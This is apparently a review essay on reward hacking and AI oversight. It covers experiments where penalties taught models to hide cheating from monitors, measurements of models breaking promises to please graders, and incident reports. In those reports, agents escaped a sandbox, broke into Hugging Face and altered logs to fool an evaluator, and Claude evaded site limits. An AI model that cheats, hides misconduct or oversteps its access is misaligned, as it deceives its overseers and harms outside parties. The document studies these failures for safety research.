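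Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model on coding tasks whenever a second model flagged cheating in its reasoning. According to Hochberg's review, limited training of this kind made the model more capable and better aligned. After prolonged training it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A developer who watched only the second model's flags would have seen steady improvement in both phases. This fits Hochberg's prediction that a penalty may work for a while and then mainly produce concealment, although the experiment did not measure the costs and detection rates in his equations.

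In another experiment that Hochberg reviews, Cundy and Gleave penalised language models for answers that a lie detector flagged. The models deceived in more than 85% of their responses when the detector was less accurate, but answered honestly when it was more accurate or when training kept them closer to their original behaviour.

The scope of the penalty also matters. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of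 trials.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests resembling those conversations but remained misaligned when working as an agent. Penalising the cheating itself, which a classifier detected during training, prevented both the cheating and its spread. Hochberg notes that this cheating was blatant and easy to detect, so the penalty met the same condition as Li and Shi's.

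Hochberg reports that OpenAI keeps its misalignment monitors out of training. When they flag a sample, the company leaves the sample's reward unchanged, because penalising it might teach models to hide misconduct. This keeps the monitors informative, but the flagged behaviour keeps whatever reward it received. The policy makes sense only if developers use the flags to find and fix the tasks that reward misconduct.

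### A reanalysis of 266 training runs

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs that Taufeeque and colleagues had released with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). The runs used two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing one visible test, while the researchers held back further tests. A *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, scored it for signs of deception. The higher the score, the more reward the model lost.

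Hochberg measured the gap between the share of programs that passed the visible test and the share that passed all the tests. A gap of 30 percentage points means that 30% of the programs passed the visible test but failed at least one of the others. The table also includes 29 runs without a penalty, which come from the same release but are not among the 266.

| Strength of the penalty | Runs | Gap above 10 points | Gap above 30 points |
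|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 22 (76%) | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 58 (67%) | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 53 (59%) | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 39 (43%) | 13 (14%) |

Hochberg acknowledges that this result goes against his thesis. The large gaps became much rarer under stronger penalties. If the penalties had mainly taught the models to hide bad programs from the probe, those gaps would have remained, because the hidden tests do not depend on the probe.

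The gaps seldom shrank because a model started to fail the visible test, though that can also happen. Hochberg compared pairs of runs that differed only in the strength of the penalty. In 58 pairs, the run with the stronger penalty had a gap at least five points smaller, and in 56 of those its model also passed all the tests more often. Some improvement was only partial, though. Gaps between 10 and 30 points occurred in 1 of the 29 runs without a penalty and in 26 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty.

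The probe's score did not reliably show which runs had improved. Of the 119 runs that scored 0.1 or less, 75 (63%) had a gap above 10 points, compared with 75 of the 147 runs (51%) that scored higher. The runs whose scores indicated the most honesty were therefore slightly worse than the others. This is partly due to the choice of cut-off. For two of the three probes, the runs that training had kept closest to the original model scored above 0.1 and had small gaps.

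Training can also change a model's internal activity so that a probe no longer measures it correctly. This happened even without a penalty, so a misleadingly low score does not prove that the penalty caused the problem. To check for such changes, the researchers fed each trained model's programs to the original model and applied the same probe to the original model's activity. This raised the score above 0.1 in 52 of the 119 runs, and 42 of those had gaps above 10 points. But 33 of the remaining 67 runs also had gaps that large, so the check missed many cases.

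Keeping the model close to its starting point was at least as effective as the penalty. The gap was below 9 points in all 60 runs with the strongest such constraint, with or without a penalty. The constraint limits how far a model can move toward any rewarded behaviour, useful or not, so developers who want large gains in ability may be unwilling to use it at that strength.

The penalty in these runs applied from the beginning, so the reanalysis does not directly test the situation that worries Hochberg most, in which developers add a penalty after a model has already learned to cheat. The gap is also an imperfect measure of dishonesty, because a program can fail a hidden test through an ordinary mistake.

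### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Penalties and hidden tests show what a model does, but not whether it writes honest programs to help the user or to satisfy the grader. To tell these motives apart, experimenters have to make the model believe that the user and the grader disagree.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes its grader likes. The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated a claim about the grader's preferences as established fact. Simply telling the model what its grader likes would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one of the paper's examples,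 a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

The method has three steps:

1. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers one option and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses the first option.

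The neutral choices were points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The first copy of the model reads that the grader likes single quotation marks and the leadership does not, and the second copy reads the reverse. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, there is a gap of 40 points in the grader's favour. The documents describe only what each party wants and never how AI systems behave, so the model cannot produce the gap by imitating an example.

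The experiments need to describe the preferences of two parties. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time, and the models assumed that other parties wanted the same thing. A model that believes its grader likes single quotation marks may use them because it infers that users like them too, which would not be reward-seeking.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the gaps showed which party each model was trained to please. They did for the grader and leadership models. The model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

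They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the models' style choices moved toward what they believed the grader wanted, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so later checkpoints were not just becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

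The most important test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

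The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. For their style measurements, Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare odds, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. Measured in odds, believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by about 68.

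The late checkpoint broke fewer promises in the right-hand column, like the warehouse robot that does whatever its scorer likes. A model that followed the leadership would have broken more promises there, and a model that kept its promises would have behaved the same way under both beliefs. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

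The late checkpoint already broke promises at about the same rate, close to 87%, before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. This is partly encouraging because it suggests that a grader that really did reward honesty could produce honest behaviour. But the honesty would depend on what the model believed about the grader, and might disappear if the model expected no grader or a careless one.

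The experiment did not vary whether anybody could notice the broken promise, so it does not directly test Byrnes's prediction that agents will learn to break rules when nobody will find out. It also provides little evidence about the publicly released o3, which had further training. It does show what a long period of reward for capability can do before developers add anything to counteract it.

### How far the result extends

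Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in two models that had learned to get reward by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on programming tasks. Believing that the grader preferred a certain style shifted the choices of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points afterwards. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way of cheating seems to have made both models more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

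The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 did not produce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

The failed replication with Olmo was a course project, and a negative result with this method is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the measurements became reliable, and their models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during a task. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs strongly enough. The result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained this way will come to favour its grader.

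### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to predict which behaviours training will strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the replicator equation, which also underlies Hochberg's theory. The prediction for each behaviour depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The team fitted the equation's learning rate to one run and compared the predictions with 318 runs. Together, the two quantities predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone, and changes to the reward accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehaviour.

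These predictions are about the reward graders gave. If a grader missed some kind of violation, the predicted reward could match the actual reward exactly while the violation became more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. Its purpose is to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. For example, *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay built around a toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

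A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment either by learning a habit specific to that environment or working out what the grader rewards. At first, the specific habit is 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. The habit doubles in frequency every 100 updates in its own environment. Reasoning about the grader doubles only every 200 updates, but updates in every environment count towards that total. The developer can run at most 2,000 updates across all environments.

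| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of each specific habit | Growth of reasoning about the grader | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁰ | Specific habit, about 100,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 2 | 2¹⁰ | Reasoning about the grader, about 5 to 1 |

The growth rates are invented, and the calculation ignores limits on how common a behaviour can become. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can similarly come to dominate if the training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

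This result would be awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy when a model learns something too narrow. Cotra's network, for example, needs training examples of thneebs in more than one colour. Varied training does not help in the same way against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader wants earns a high reward in every environment.

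But by the same calculation, updates in every environment would also strengthen a wish to do what the user intended, provided that it led to as much reward as reward-seeking. It leads to less wherever a grader rewards something the user did not want. The prediction therefore depends on both the number of environments and how many of them have flawed graders.

### Allowing the short cut during training

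Developers cannot find and repair every flawed grader. *Inoculation prompting* changes the model's instructions instead of the reward. Developers tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is acceptable, then remove that permission afterward.

In the warehouse, if the manager could not stop the scoring system from rewarding trips through the aisle, they might put up a notice during training saying that the aisle is open. The robot would still learn to use the shortcut, but it would no longer learn that ignoring a prohibition is rewarded. After taking the notice down, the manager would hope the robot had learned to cross only with permission.

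MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues found that learning to cheat on tests led to much broader misconduct. The method addresses this problem by allowing the cheating, so that a model can do it without seeing itself as disobedient. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that permission also lets a model that aims to follow its instructions earn nearly as much reward as one that aims for reward itself, so training favours the reward-seeking model less strongly.

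Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. They cite Dubiński and colleagues, who warn in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can leave misconduct in place but make it depend on cues in the context. The robot might cross whenever it saw a notice resembling the one from training, whatever the notice said. Inoculation also gives the robot no experience of keeping the rule to its own disadvantage, because during training there was no rule to keep.

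### Rewarding an honest confession

Models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts, and *confession training* rewards them for admitting this afterwards. After finishing a task, the model reports what it did, and a second grader scores the report only for honesty. Hochberg's agent, by contrast, was rewarded for reporting that a task was impossible instead of cheating on it.

The result depends on keeping the two scores separate. Suppose a model has cheated on a task worth 1 point. It gets another point if the second grader accepts its account as honest, and that grader detects 20% of false accounts. The table shows the model's average reward.

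| Effect of discovered cheating on the task score | Confesses | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| The model loses the point for the task | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |

If the confession and the task are scored separately, a model earns more reward by confessing than by denying, as long as the grader detects at least some lies. If the model also loses its task reward when it confesses, denying earns more unless the grader detects more than half of the lies. Children at the punitive school in West Africa faced a similar choice, because admitting that they had peeked was itself dangerous.

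Redwood Research treats a separately rewarded confession as its own episode. A reward-seeker, which cares only about its reward in the current episode, then has no reason to hide what it did in the previous one and should confess if honest accounts score well. A schemer, which has a long-term aim, might still deny its misconduct to avoid correction. Confession training may therefore work better on reward-seekers.

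Rewarding confessions does not make the short cut less attractive, because the model in the first row keeps its point for the task, but it helps developers find and repair the tasks that reward cheating. If developers instead used confessions to reduce the reward for those attempts, the incentives in the second row would return. To confess, the model must also recognise that it did something wrong. A program that happens to suit the visible tests may count as concealed cheating in Hochberg's sense even if the model does not know that it has anything to confess.

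### Training against the warning signs

Developers who can measure reward-seeking may try to train it away directly, which Redwood Research warns could repeat the problem with monitors. Redwood proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training process inside an isolated system. A simple reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, which would reveal its motive. If developers penalised models for accepting, a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer rather than stop seeking reward.

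Such training could also select for what Redwood Research calls *influence-seekers*, models that will give up reward now to keep influencing how the AI behaves, which makes them harder to notice. No experiment has yet shown this happening in a large model. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training, as Hochberg recommends for monitors. But if every new model fails those tests, they still have to choose between releasing a model they know is misaligned, training harder against signs of misalignment, and falling behind their competitors.

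## Observations of systems in use

The o3 experiments depended on beliefs that researchers had planted in the model. Companies have also published accounts of models that misbehaved while people were using or testing them. These accounts show what happens outside a designed experiment, but it is harder to tell from them whether training caused the misbehavior.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

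On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

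OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift towards flattery larger.

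An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose somebody asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 10% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one at about 29%, so three changes that each moved 10% of the total weight from the main signal to thumbs ratings would together favor flattery, even though each would seem harmless when tested alone. OpenAI's other changes may not have had the same effect as adding weight to thumbs ratings.

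In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A user who asks for advice on a business plan can press thumbs-up within seconds but may need a year to find out that the advice was bad. Waiting for the outcome would give a better signal but make credit assignment harder.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's tests before release measured it. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. That trial was a poor check on the update's new reward because both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

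OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's rolled-back update is fairly good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to please people at the expense of a rule. The sycophancy appeared with the update, and OpenAI itself names users' approval as a likely contributor. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models on a test for sycophancy. Its earlier tests of the separate changes could not do this because they did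 not look for flattery. It is also unclear whether the model had acquired a habit of agreeing or was acting on beliefs about what earns reward, which the reward-seeking measurements were designed to distinguish.

### Agents looking for benchmark answers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit a security flaw in software. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Users' approval had little to do with what happened during the testing.

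A technical report by OpenAI describes what followed. Some agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. They concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered parts of its systems by using flaws in its software and login credentials that people had left exposed online. Agents working on separate tasks helped one another by leaving messages in the internal service. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

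ExploitGym was a test rather than a training run, so the explanation must lie in what the models had learned earlier. OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had earned reward for similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to make a website post show a particular time, which the site offered no way to set, so it took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. Both received reward, which made such behaviour more likely.

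The share of attempts that involved cheating rose over the training runs that led to the research model. Most of the cheating was relatively mild, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts. In one run, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside the limits of their task.

Tasks that seemed impossible made the cheating worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. As in Hochberg's model, agents had the most to gain from cheating when honest work earned them nothing. But agents also became more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, and they rarely gave up, so hard tasks may have led to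 cheating partly by giving agents more time to look for other routes.

Some agents altered or erased their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated evaluator. This makes sense only if they expected the evaluator to check a record of their work as well as the final answer. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents were quite open about the deception in their chain of thought, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

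Hiding a violation from the scorer is close to what Byrnes expects of agents trained on visible results. But the case does not show that an earlier penalty taught these agents to hide. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without the penalty. The evidence better supports a simpler explanation, that rewarding results reinforced cheating because the reward did not penalize the method. The rising rates fit this explanation, though a model that was becoming more capable would also have found more ways to cheat.

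OpenAI later compared how often a model would compromise systems outside its task when given the brief instructions used for research models and when given the instructions and software of the company's coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level with the Codex setup. The Codex instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, so the agents' conduct depended heavily on their setting. The test does not show that they had learned a rule they would follow elsewhere.

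### What OpenAI plans to reward

OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour in more of its training. It will also train models to be more honest about what they did, how certain they are and where they may have failed. An agent given a broken task could then receive some reward for reporting the problem, whereas previously it could receive reward only for an answer.

Hochberg's version of this idea depends on checking some of the reports. This would be difficult for the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, because a task may have a solution even if every model so far has failed to find it.

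OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, with alerts that can reach staff at any hour. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But alerts help only if people act on them. On 27 June, a security tool had already flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

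Outsiders checked part of this account. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, and three people, including Ajeya Cotra, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods begin after the training incidents in May, so the evidence about what training rewarded comes mainly from OpenAI.

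### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
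- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most of the cases, Claude looked for a way past a restriction when it should have stopped.

The best-known case fits that description less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on one page, which belonged to the Philadelphia police, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was open to the public, so the model did not have to get around any barrier. It may have failed to treat the form as something real people would read. A penalty for evading restrictions would not have covered this mistake.

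The same news story also describes a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. This is closer to the warehouse robot's problem, because stopping would have left the last part of the task undone.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police took a more serious view, objecting that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* adds that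 the police called the episode "unacceptable" and wanted AI companies to restrict their models.

Critics also objected to how long Anthropic took to notice. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 81 days after the model submitted the form. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), argues that the company knew too little about what its models were doing at the time.

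That article also reports that Anthropic admitted its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. This suggests that the training on good conduct covered too few of the situations in which Claude now works. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues saw a similar gap when safety training on chat conversations left their model misaligned as an agent. A reward for finishing tasks could also explain why Claude kept going when it reached a fee, since stopping would have left the task unfinished. But the October cases come from evaluations and internal use, and they do not show which training rewards produced the behaviour.

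Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has added to check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders, but the model doesn't learn from a block unless developers use it in training.

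### Obstacles and enemies

An agent can evade a restriction without being hostile to whoever imposed it, so these incidents don't by themselves show machines turning on the people in charge of them, as the drone does in the thought experiment. Suppose the manager puts a gate across the forbidden aisle and the robot learns to push it open. If the robot does this only to take the short cut, it will ignore the gate when its next delivery lies in the other direction. A robot that was hostile to the manager would interfere with the gate even when this did not help with a delivery.

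Most of the evidence from OpenAI's incident suggests the agents saw restrictions as obstacles. They mainly discussed the tasks they could not solve, and looked for answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. Anthropic found that the models kept working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence of their actions.

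The mistaken belief that the systems were simulated does not fully excuse the attacks. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked. It seems to have given the task too much weight relative to the harm to others. That is a serious fault, but it does not imply a wish to harm anyone or escape control.

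An agent that isn't hostile can still be unsafe, since it may disable a monitor that stands in its way. OpenAI's agents had already taken a step towards this when they tampered with material meant for the evaluator. Whether an agent is hostile matters more for choosing a remedy. If it is only trying to get past an obstacle, a rewarded way to stop removes much of its reason to continue, but an agent that opposed its overseer for other reasons could take the reward and keep looking for opportunities.

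### Missing comparisons and missing cases

The day-care study in Haifa included four centres without a fine, which showed researchers how lateness changed without one. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparison group of models that were identical except for the suspected reward. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This is a useful estimate of how often the model misbehaves in that test, which had internet access and no cyber safeguards, but it cannot show which part of the model's training was responsible.

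Companies also decide what to publish, and they sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But outsiders then have less to check, and a company that publishes many incidents may look worse than one that investigates less or keeps its findings private. Counting disclosures is therefore a poor way to compare how well companies' models follow rules.

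Other incidents may have gone undetected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four security incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and the company found it only while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

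The wider search is reassuring, but it was tested on only four known incidents. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, if it caught or missed each one independently. The search could also be more likely to miss unknown incidents, because the known ones may be the easiest to detect. Most of the 481 million transcripts may have given Claude no opportunity or reason to break out, so four incidents do not mean that it breaks out once in 120 million attempts.
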